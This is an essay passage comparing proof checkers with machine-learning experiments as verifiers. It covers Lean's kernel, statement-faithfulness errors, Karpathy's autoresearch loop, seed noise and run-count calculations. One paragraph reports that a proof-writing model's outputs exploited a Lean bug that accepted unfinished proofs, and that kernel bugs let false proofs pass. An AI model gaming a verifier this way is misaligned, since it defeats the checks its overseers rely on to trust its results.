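# Do experiments verify machine learning ideas the way proof checkers verify proofs?

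## What does a proof checker certify, and what does an experiment certify?

Automated machine learning research uses AI systems to find better ways of building AI systems. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, proposes a change to a training method, runs an experiment and reads the score. If the score beats that of the incumbent, the best version so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. This keep-if-better loop can run for days without anyone looking at the individual results, so the outcome depends heavily on the test that decides which changes to keep.

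Mathematicians have a similar cycle with a different test. An AI system writes a proof, and a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, accepts or rejects it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial maps, and credited it to the model Claude Fable 5, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). A formal proof then confirmed the counterexample, using a statement of the conjecture that was already in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of mathematical problems that Google DeepMind maintains.

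Proof checkers and experiments are both verifiers, procedures that accept or reject a proposed result. How well a verifier works depends on the probability that it accepts a bad result and the probability that it rejects a good one. Neither probability means much alone, since a procedure that rejects everything never accepts a bad result. Lean Kernel Arena's page for *sonanoda*, an experimental proof checker, lists results for the two kinds of error separately. The checker rejected all 49 invalid test cases and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones.

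Experiments are usually described in statistical terms. An idea's true effect is the average change in score it would produce over very many runs. The false positive rate is the share of ideas with no benefit that the check accepts. Power is the probability that the check detects a true effect of a given size, so the check wrongly rejects ideas with that effect at a rate of one minus the power.

### What a proof checker does

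Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. The proof may come from a person, a search program or a language model. Lean turns it into a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks whether that term establishes the stated theorem from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. MIT's *Lecture 14* (2026), a set of course notes, compares the proof term to a certificate in cryptography. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because confidence in the result depends on the kernel.

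A proof checker's verdict is repeatable: the same kernel gives the same answer for the same proof term on any machine, so running the check again guards against little besides a computer fault. Checking also takes little effort compared with human refereeing. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the First Proof project needed a pool of thirty expert referees, with two or three per submission, to grade 39 AI solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose.

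A proof checker's verdict holds for every case the theorem covers. If the theorem is about all whole numbers, no untested number could overturn it. By contrast, HorizonMath, a set of mostly unsolved problems, has a grading program that accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision. Even a very close match is only evidence, and HorizonMath's own description treats accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. A machine learning experiment is more like that numerical match than like a proof.

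Proof checkers do accept wrong proofs, though rarely. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For high-risk cases it recommends Comparator, a tool that builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and checks that the theorem is identical to a trusted copy. Comparator also rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, which blocks the simplest way to cheat, declaring the desired result as an axiom.

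In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs through which a malicious program could get a proof of a false statement accepted. *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol and which did not work against Comparator. *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), from six days later, describes the second, which did. Both bugs had to be exploited deliberately, but a loophole can also matter without a human attacker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an earlier bug, outside the kernel, that let Lean report success on unfinished proofs. It turned up in at least three solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. So "almost never accepts a wrong proof" is fair for honest work, but somewhat generous when the proofs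 come from a system rewarded for each accepted proof.

Correct arguments fail to get through the checker much more often. An argument may rely on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's mathematical library, so the prover has to recreate them first. A rejected proof therefore doesn't show that a conjecture is false. To show that, someone has to prove its negation and get that proof through the same checker.

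### The gap between the formal statement and the intended one

Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but Lean cannot test whether that statement means what its author had in mind.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a textbook example of two faulty Lean versions of the sentence "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". One omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. The other reverses the order of "for every" and "there exists", so the theorem is only that for each point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large. Choosing x equal to y proves this. The kernel would accept that proof, even though the theorem doesn't establish that the function has a maximum.

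Formal statements of research problems can contain the same small errors. *Formal Conjectures* once included a Lean version of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about extending certain sets of whole numbers to "perfect difference sets modulo v", where v is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports that this version accidentally allowed v = 0, in which case nothing wraps around. Lean's conventions can also cause errors, because subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero returns zero.

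It is hard to say how common such errors are. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 of them in a collection that now holds 7,559 statements, but that counts only the errors somebody noticed. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) judged that 110 of 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects differed in substance from their informal sources. They had searched the projects' histories for suspected discrepancies, so the proportion is not an estimate for Lean projects in general. A more informative result is that the best of six language models sorted faithful statements from unfaithful ones with 83% accuracy. They also point to a recent OpenAI manuscript that requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape made of points, edges and triangles) but whose Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

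The gap is serious, but it is in the statement, which people can read before any search for a proof begins and which is usually far shorter than the proof. Reviewers for *Formal Conjectures* read each contribution, contributors prove small test facts about new definitions, and automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. A suspiciously easy proof or disproof is often the first sign that a statement is wrong. Once a statement is right, it doesn't need to be checked again for each new proof.

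### One turn of the autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy's code repository *autoresearch* (2026) is a compact example of the keep-if-better loop in machine learning. It appeared in March 2026, and the pattern is now nicknamed the "Karpathy loop", according to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026).

The script being improved trains a small language model, which is a large formula whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run starts with random weights and feeds the model one batch of text after another. After each batch, it adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that came next. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

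After training, the script measures how badly the model predicts text on which it did not train. This is the validation loss. Autoresearch states it in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂, … are the tokens (the chunks the text is split into), p is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A lower score is better. A score of 1.0 corresponds to a geometric average probability of one half per byte. Dividing by bytes matters because the agent may change the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are each harder to predict, so a loss per token would penalise the model for using one.

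The project has three core files. A person writes program.md, which contains the agent's instructions. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and the training procedure, and may change anything in it. The agent must not edit prepare.py, which contains the data preparation and evaluation code.

Suppose the current best version scores 0.990, and the agent decides to halve the batch size, the amount of text processed between weight updates. It edits train.py and trains the model for five minutes by the clock, not counting startup and compilation. If the new score is 0.987, the agent keeps the edit because the score is lower, and 0.987 becomes the score to beat. If the new score is 0.991, the agent restores the old file. Either way, it then tries another change. Karpathy expects about 12 such experiments an hour and about 100 in a night.

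The fixed five-minute training limit makes all experiments on one machine comparable, whatever the agent changes, but it also affects which changes count as improvements. A change that helps the model learn more from each batch but slows training may lose because fewer batches fit into the five minutes. The same change might win on a faster graphics processor. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for one platform and one time budget, and that results are not comparable across platforms.

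The loop Karpathy describes uses the same validation text for every decision to keep or revert a change. That makes the text a selection set, meaning data used to choose between candidates. The loop has no held-out set, which is data never used for that choice. Karpathy has acknowledged the risk of overfitting to the validation text, according to *Auto-research* by the newsletter writer adlrocha. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that most automated research systems use a single score both to guide the search and to certify what it finds, and argues that certification needs evidence the search never uses.

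### What one good score can support

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the success of the loop by its signal, which it calls "scalar and unambiguous": validation loss either fell or it did not. As a description of the number, this is right. The ambiguity comes in when somebody concludes something from the number. A score of 0.987 against 0.990 might serve as support for any of these claims, which form a ladder from weak to strong:

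1. This run produced this number, with this code, seed, machine and validation text.
2. The new script scores better on average, over many runs with different seeds.
3. Halving the batch size caused the improvement, and a bug or a lucky match with some other setting did not.
4. Halving the batch size also helps on other data, with other models and in large training runs.

The run certifies only that it produced the number, and only if the evaluation code is intact. Autoresearch protects that code by telling the agent not to modify prepare.py. Comparator enforces the corresponding rule for proofs by comparing the submitted theorem with a copy that the prover cannot access.

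Checking a formal proof again gives the same verdict, the proof itself shows why the theorem holds, and the theorem's statement specifies where it applies. However, the statement may not be the one that was intended. Experiments have the same problem, since a low loss after five minutes is only a proxy for what researchers want.

How strongly the comparison suggests that the new script is better on average depends on how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their seed, how many runs were compared, and how many other ideas were tested. The best of a hundred scores is more likely to be high by luck than a single score is. Fresh runs of both scripts can settle the question, but they take more compute.

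More runs do not show what caused the difference. If the edit introduced a bug that happens to lower the score, the bug will lower it in every run. An experiment has internal validity if the difference comes from the thing it was meant to vary. In machine learning, this depends largely on implementation and tuning. For example, the old script may have a poorly suited learning rate (the size of each shift in the weights), and a better one might have closed the gap without any new idea.

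The claim about other data, other models and larger runs concerns external validity, meaning how far a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A held-out set tests only whether the gain holds on new text of the same kind. A five-minute run on one graphics processor is a proxy experiment, a small stand-in for a training run that may use many thousands of times as much compute, and only larger runs can show whether the changes that help in the proxy still help at larger scale.

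## How much do results vary when the same experiment is repeated?

How much we can conclude from the 0.003 gain in the batch-size example depends on how much the scores of two runs of the same script would differ. The usual measure is the noise floor, the standard deviation of the score across runs that differ only in their seed.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a language model with 163 million weights, then tried eight changes to the script, one run each. Six of them lowered the loss on test text, by between 0.013 and 0.09 from a baseline of 3.692. (This loss is an average per token, so it is not comparable with bits per byte.) Thomas then ran the unchanged script again with the same seed, on another machine more than a month later, and got a model with exactly the same weights. Changing only the seed lowered the loss to 3.673 in one run and 3.654 in another.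 TheSecond of these improvements, 0.038, was larger than those from three of the six helpful changes.

### Where the variation comes from

Different starting weights lead to different models. The order of the data matters too, since each weight update depends on all the updates before it. Many scripts add more randomness, such as dropout, which switches off a random share of the model's internal signals at every step.

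Thomas tried to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of later randomness. The standard deviation of the losses in the post is 0.0085 when only the starting weights change, 0.006 when only the later randomness changes, and 0.019 when both do. (The post's figures for the first two are too high because the calculation leaves out a division.) Three runs per condition are too few to support Thomas's conclusion that the starting weights matter quite a lot and the later randomness very little. If the two sources were independent, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.010, not 0.019, which gives an idea of how rough these estimates are.

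Chance can affect reinforcement learning in more ways. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, and the weight updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to locate items on a computer screen, states that the seed controls which 8,000 prompts the run uses, their order, and the random draws within the model's attempts. Those attempts are also the training data, so a lucky attempt early on can change what the model learns later.

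Hardware can add variation even when the seed is fixed. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. When a model writes a long answer, a rounding difference can change one token, and everything after that token may then change too. Thomas's identical weights show that exact repetition is possible, although Thomas needed extra settings to achieve it in another project.

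Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computer clusters. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, differed between clusters by up to 8 percentage points, with each score averaged over ten runs. Random variation in the models' answers would produce a range of roughly 4 points among five such averages even on identical hardware, so the hardware may not explain the whole gap.

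Finally, scores depend on which version of the model researchers test. Training scripts save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals, and scores rise and fall from one to the next even near the end of training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights.

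### What the usual error bar leaves out

Papers that report an accuracy with an error bar often compute it from the number of test questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and 76% correct, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the usual 95% error bar extends about twice that far on either side. This sampling error describes how much the score would vary if the same model answered different questions of the same kind. It doesn't include variation from training, so the error bar would be the same even if retraining the model moved its score by 10 points.

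Sampling error itself has two parts, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates with a standard identity:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

The second part exists because language models usually draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only this part. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If both models always give the same answers, repeating the test will always give the same scores. But drawing 100 new questions would typically move each score by about 5 points, so the lead of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better.

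Comparing two models question by question removes much of this noise, since similar models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. If the two scores are treated as independent, they must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. But the calculation doesn't include variation between training runs, so a 4-point difference between two trained models can be real and still disappear when they are retrained with different seeds.

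The best-known measurements of noise in reasoning tests cover variation in a trained model's answers, not variation from retraining. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on three mathematics tests with 20 seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in their text. The upper figure cannot be a standard deviation, because the maximum for 30 questions answered independently is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the lowest and highest runs. In the paper's main results table, the standard deviations for the same nine models are 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.2 to 1.4 points on MATH500, which has 500 questions.

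Even the smaller figures are large compared with many claimed improvements. Open-RS1's developers reported strong gains from training an existing model further with reinforcement learning. In the re-evaluation, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while the model it started from scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, scored 37.0%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues judged it the only one of that group with robust gains across the tests.

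Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured how much scores vary when training is repeated. They were fine-tuning language models (training existing models further) to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared training recipes and data sets using single runs. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The test questions stayed the same and the model always chose its most probable token, so generating the answers added no randomness. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. This was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they report that it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They estimate the sampling error of a test this size at 3.4 points either way, and the variation from training at roughly twice that.

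That "twice" is largely due to one bad run. Two of the scores are 0.2 points apart, but the third model partly collapsed, failing to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Still, occasional collapses are misleading, because a researcher who saw only two good runs would conclude that the recipe is very stable.

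Training variation is sometimes smaller than sampling error. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones. In 16 of 24 languages, the variation between seeds was smaller than the sampling error from the limited number of sentences. Which error is larger depends on the size of the test and what it measures, so a researcher has to check both errors.

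### Pretraining experiments with little noise

Results can vary very little when pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, is repeated. Meister and colleagues trained models with 1.27 billion weights that differed only in their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. To measure run-to-run variation, they retrained the models for five of the tokenizers with new starting weights. The standard deviation on validation text was 0.00041 bits per byte. A difference between two runs contains the noise of both, so they counted a change as larger than run-to-run variation only if it exceeded 2√2 times that figure, or about 0.0012.

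Sixteen of 25 single changes to the tokenizer passed this threshold on validation text. Building the tokenizer from English text alone raised the loss by 0.033, about 80 times the noise floor, while tuning one of the algorithms changed it by 0.00002.

By this measure, the drop from 0.990 to 0.987 in the batch-size example would stand out clearly from the noise. But these models train for far longer than the five minutes of an autoresearch run, and the retrained runs all used the same data order, so the noise in autoresearch may well be higher. The noise floor also depends on the text. It was 0.0023 for one language in the training data and 0.0146 across 214 languages, most of which were not in the training data.

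*The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (Monea, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement much larger than the variation between repeated runs. A looped transformer is a language model that applies the same layers several times to each token. Monea and colleagues changed how the later passes use the memory that the first pass writes, and trained each of their smallest models, with about 150 million weights, on four random seeds. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The largest standard deviation across seeds for any of these models was 0.08, and the new design beat the ordinary looped one by 0.40 to 1.05.

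In a second comparison, between two hybrid designs, the gaps were 0.04 to 0.13. Gaps this small would be hard to distinguish from noise at the largest noise figure, but both designs used the same four seeds, and the new one did better with every seed. The difference between runs sharing a seed varied much less than a standard deviation of 0.08 would suggest. The larger models had one run each, so interpreting their results requires assuming that noise does not grow with model size.

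This noise is also much lower than in Thomas's experiment, although the models are about the same size. A standard deviation of 0.08 at a perplexity of 17.6 corresponds to about 0.005 in loss, a quarter of Thomas's 0.019. Thomas trained on 3.3 billion tokens and used dropout, while the looped models were trained on 20 billion tokens. Neither study isolates the cause of the difference, so the noise measured in one project is a poor guide to the noise in another.

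Repeating the main runs takes too much compute for most pretraining papers, so a common compromise is to repeat a run that needs less. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) reports loss improvements of 0.042 to 0.068 from single runs at five model sizes, and supports them with three seeds at one small size, trained on half the usual amount of data.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added the web address of each document to the training text, which raised a model's average over ten tasks from 55.7% to 56.7%. To estimate the noise, they ran the last 10% of a standard model's training three times, each time on different data. The ten-task average had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while single tasks varied by up to 0.9 points.

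The noise estimate of 0.1 points, a tenth of the gain, is probably too low for models trained separately from the start, because the three runs shared their starting weights and nine tenths of their training. It also leaves out sampling error, which is roughly half a point for each model's average with about 1,000 questions per task, although part of that cancels because both models answered the same questions. The method also scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher at three other model sizes and on two other collections of text, which is better evidence for the gain.

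### The signal-to-noise ratio of a benchmark

Whether a given amount of noise matters depends on how far apart the candidates are. Heineman and colleagues turned this into a number for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They take a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute and define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / its mean score

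and the signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second. Suppose 25 models score between 40% and 50% with a mean of 45%, and the last checkpoints of a typical model have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is 0.22, the noise is 0.011, and the ratio is 20.

Estimating noise from the final checkpoints of a single run avoids retraining. Heineman and colleagues tested this shortcut by training ten models with a billion weights that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in data order. Benchmarks on which the final checkpoints varied a lot also tended to vary a lot between those runs, with R² values (the share of variation that one quantity accounts for in another) of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. The shortcut is therefore good at ranking benchmarks by noisiness, but measuring how much results vary between runs still requires retraining,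 because the correlation can be high even if the two kinds of noise differ in size.

The ratio of signal to noise predicts how often the better of two small models correctly indicates which of two large ones is better. Across benchmarks, it accounted for 63% of the variation in that success rate, whereas signal alone and noise alone predicted little. A benchmark with little noise is still useless if all models get the same score on it, and a noisy one can work if the models' scores are far enough apart.

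Of the three changes to benchmarks that helped, the simplest was to average a model's score over several checkpoints, which raised the success rate for a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Another was to drop the noisiest parts of a test. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 best subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, its signal-to-noise ratio increased and the success rate rose by 2.6 points, even though the test was shorter.

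The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte, computed on the text of the correct answer. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and the success rate rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. Small models solve hardly any of these problems, so their accuracy stays near zero whatever researchers change. But the probability they assign to the correct answer improves long before they can produce it. The new score therefore doesn't measure whether a model can solve the problem.

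Even when the ratio is high, a keep-if-better loop may not reliably tell whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. The signal is the distance between the best and worst models in the group, but the candidate and incumbent are usually almost the same. In the example with a ratio of 20, if the 25 models were evenly spaced, neighbours would be less than one standard deviation apart.

### Quiet and loud experiments

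In these studies, the loss on a large body of text varies least when an experiment is repeated, because it averages over a great many tokens and each token contributes a graded amount instead of a pass or a fail. Average scores over many tasks vary more, and scores on single tasks vary more still. Scores vary most on short tests where answers are sampled randomly and marked only right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning experiments often combine these problems, because researchers judge them by accuracy and the gains they look for are small. *QLPO* (2026) compares two training methods on two models, with three seeds each. The new method's average accuracy was 0.3 and 0.4 points higher, but the standard deviations were 0.4 to 0.7, so these gains could be noise. In the same runs, the new method shortened the models' answers by 27% and 49%, an effect that was clear with every seed.

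In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), the seed determines which method solves a larger share of competition problems in one attempt. The new method led 8.6% to 7.6% with the main experiment's seed, but lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. When the score was the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, the new method won with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

The amount of random variation between runs can depend on what is being tested. *PRIOR* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a model that answers questions about images. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.19 points for one starting version and 1.08 for the other. On one of the five tests, the second version's standard deviation reached 3.36 points. An estimate of noise based only on an existing method may therefore be wrong for the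 new method being compared with it.

Results from larger models may vary less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations below 0.5 points for a programming model with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion, using three seeds. But this compares only two models, and the model that partly collapsed in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's work had 36 billion weights, of which it used about 4 billion for each token.

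An agent that tunes a pretraining script by its validation loss, as in autoresearch, is using one of the scores that vary least when a run is repeated. If it tuned a reinforcement learning recipe on a 30-question competition instead, its score would be among the most variable. The agent couldn't tell from the two scores alone that one was much noisier than the other.

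## How many runs does it take to tell whether an idea helps?

Researchers who know the noise floor of an experiment can work out how many runs a comparison needs. Call the noise floor s and the idea's true effect d, and suppose they run the incumbent and the new candidate once each. Since both runs are noisy, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. If scores follow a bell curve, the version that is truly better gets the better score with probability

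Φ(d / 1.41s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. When d equals s, the result is 76%.

In the batch-size example, the gain was 0.003 bits per byte. If that is the true effect, the better script would win practically every comparison when the noise floor is 0.0004, which is roughly what Meister and colleagues measured in much longer runs. With a noise floor of 0.003, it would lose about one comparison in four.

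### Runs per arm

The usual remedy is to run each version (each arm of the comparison) n times and compare the averages. The standard deviation of the difference, which statisticians call its standard error, then falls to s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. An idea that does nothing passes 5% of the time. For a real effect to pass 80% of the time, the conventional target for power, it must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting d = 2.80 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

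n = 2 × 2.80² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 (s/d)²

| True effect | Chance that the better version wins with one run each | Runs per arm for 80% power, noise known | Runs per arm for 80% power, noise estimated from the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 92% | 4 | 6 |
| s | 76% | 16 | 17 |
| s/2 | 64% | 63 | 64 |
| s/4 | 57% | 252 | 253 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. With a noise floor of 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models. Three runs per arm, as in several of the studies above, give 80% power only for effects of at least about 2.3s, or about 3s if the noise is estimated from the same six runs.

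*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest improvement that would justify deployment, since detecting anything smaller wastes runs. This works well for a single decision about an expensive change, but it is awkward for a keep-if-better loop, which relies on many small gains. If ten gains of half the noise floor add up, the final script is better than the original by five times the noise floor, and one run of each script would almost certainly show the difference. Establishing any one of those gains would take 63 runs per arm.

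### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can sometimes save runs by giving both arms the same seeds and comparing the scores seed by seed. If a seed happens to produce good starting weights, both versions benefit and the luck cancels in the difference. How much cancels depends on ρ, the correlation between the two versions' scores across seeds:

n = 15.7 (1 − ρ)(s/d)²

A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs to a tenth, and a correlation of zero saves nothing. With few seeds and no correlation, pairing makes a difference somewhat harder to detect, because the test estimates the noise from only n differences instead of 2n scores. With three seeds, a paired test requires an average difference of 4.3 standard errors, while an unpaired test requires 2.8.

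Pairing helps only if the seed affects the loss in a similar way with and without the change being tested. If researchers change the size of the model, the same seed produces different starting weights. Even when both arms start from identical weights, small differences early in training can grow until the two runs have little in common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss varied between runs of models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when starting weights and data order both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. So fixing the data order removed about 14% of the variance, and fixing the starting weights removed about 23%. Each standard deviation comes from only five models, but they suggest that sharing only the data order or only the starting weights between arms saves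 few runs.

In the results that Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, pairing runs by seed helps for one measure but not for another. They trained language models on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, for 500 steps before the usual pretraining on text. They repeated the comparison with three seeds for one model with 3 billion weights. The baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten tasks, and the gains with the same seeds were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The standard deviation of these gains is 0.12, whereas unrelated runs as noisy as the baseline would give about 0.3.

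They also measured how well the models repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text. The loss on this task changed by −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040, a slightly wider spread than unrelated runs would give. Three seeds are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but pairing that helps on one measure may not help on another.

### Significant results and null results from too few runs

A test with low power misses most real effects, and it also exaggerates the ones it finds. Suppose an idea's true effect is one noise floor and researchers compare single runs. The difference must exceed 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s, to be significant. So every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect at least 2.77 times. More runs lower the threshold, so a significant result no longer requires so much luck:

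| Runs per arm (true effect = s) | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average size of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2.8s | 3.4s |
| 3 | 23% | 1.6s | 2.1s |
| 16 | 81% | 0.7s | 1.1s |

With one run per arm, about 1 significant result in 28 has the wrong sign. These figures assume that researchers know the noise floor. If they estimate it from three runs per arm, power drops from 23% to about 16%.

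The keep-if-better rule has no significance threshold, but it also favors lucky runs. Suppose the loop reruns the current best version for each comparison. A helpful idea with a true effect of s shows an average gain of 1.6s in the comparisons it wins. An idea that does nothing wins half its comparisons, with an average gain of 1.1s in those wins. It is therefore hard to tell useful changes from useless ones by their recorded gains.

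The loop discards any candidate that loses, even though a candidate whose real improvement equals the noise floor loses 24% of the time. Researchers sometimes make a similar mistake when they conclude from a non-significant difference that a new method is "on par" with an old one. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models train on their own output, recommends reporting the test's statistical power whenever a comparison finds no difference.

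To support a claim of equality, researchers need a different test. They first choose a margin δ below which a difference would not matter, then test whether the data rule out any difference as large as δ. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive the number of runs this takes when the two methods are exactly equal. At the usual 5% level and 80% power, their formula comes to

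n ≈ 17.1 (s/δ)²

Establishing that two methods are equal within some margin takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of that size. Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The score measured how well the model separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not establish equality within 0.01. Knopov and Shvai's simulations show that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so with two runs per method, and that an 80% chance would require twelve.

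The figure of twelve is very uncertain because it depends on the noise floor, which is hard to estimate from four runs. Knopov and Shvai's 95% interval for the required number of runs goes from 4 to 3,542. A larger pilot helps, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds. With ten seeds, the interval would still extend from about half the estimate to more than three times it. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with the upper end of the confidence interval for the noise led to too few runs much less often.

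### The share of accepted ideas that really help

Whether an accepted idea is likely to be real also depends on the base rate, the share of proposed ideas that truly help. If b is the base rate, the share of accepted ideas that are real is

b × power / (b × power + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ideas (5%) each help by one noise floor, and the other 950 do nothing. The tests in this table are one-sided, because a loop is used only to find improvements, and each has 80% power.

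| Rule for accepting an idea | Runs per arm (approximate) | Helpful ideas accepted | Useless ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better score in one run | 1 | 38 | 475 | 7% |
| Test at the 5% level | 13 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Test at the 1% level | 20 | 40 | 10 | 81% |
| Test at the 0.04% level | 35 | 40 | 0.4 | 99% |

Winning a single run raises the probability that an idea helps from 5% to 7%, and losing lowers it to 2.5%, so neither result should change anyone's mind much. The significance test is far better, but more than half of the ideas it accepts still don't help. A finding that is "significant at the 5% level" therefore doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being true.

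Tightening the significance level from 5% to 0.04% cuts the number of useless ideas accepted by a factor of more than 100 and requires less than three times as many runs. In theory, then, an experiment can get quite close to the near-zero false positive rate of a proof checker.

A very strict test relies on the bell curve being accurate far from the mean, and occasional collapses like the one Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw make that doubtful. The share of accepted ideas that are real also still depends on how many of the tested ideas help. If only 1 idea in 10,000 helped, 17% of the ideas that passed the 0.04% test would be real. By contrast, nearly every proof that a checker accepts is correct, even though a proof search may well produce thousands of failed attempts for each correct proof.

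Single runs may still be the better choice if the only goal is a better score. Not counting runs of the incumbent, 1,000 runs can test 1,000 ideas once each, which yields 38 helpful changes. With 13 runs per idea, the same 1,000 runs test 77 ideas and yield about 3. If the useless changes really have no effect, the single-run loop ends up with a much better script, though a cluttered one, and nobody knows which changes matter.

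The argument for single runs fails if many of an agent's ideas do harm. An idea that worsens the score by one noise floor still wins 24% of its single-run comparisons. So if such ideas are more than about three times as common as equally large improvements, accepting every winner makes the script worse on average. A log of single-run scores is poor evidence of how common harmful ideas are.

### How many runs studies use

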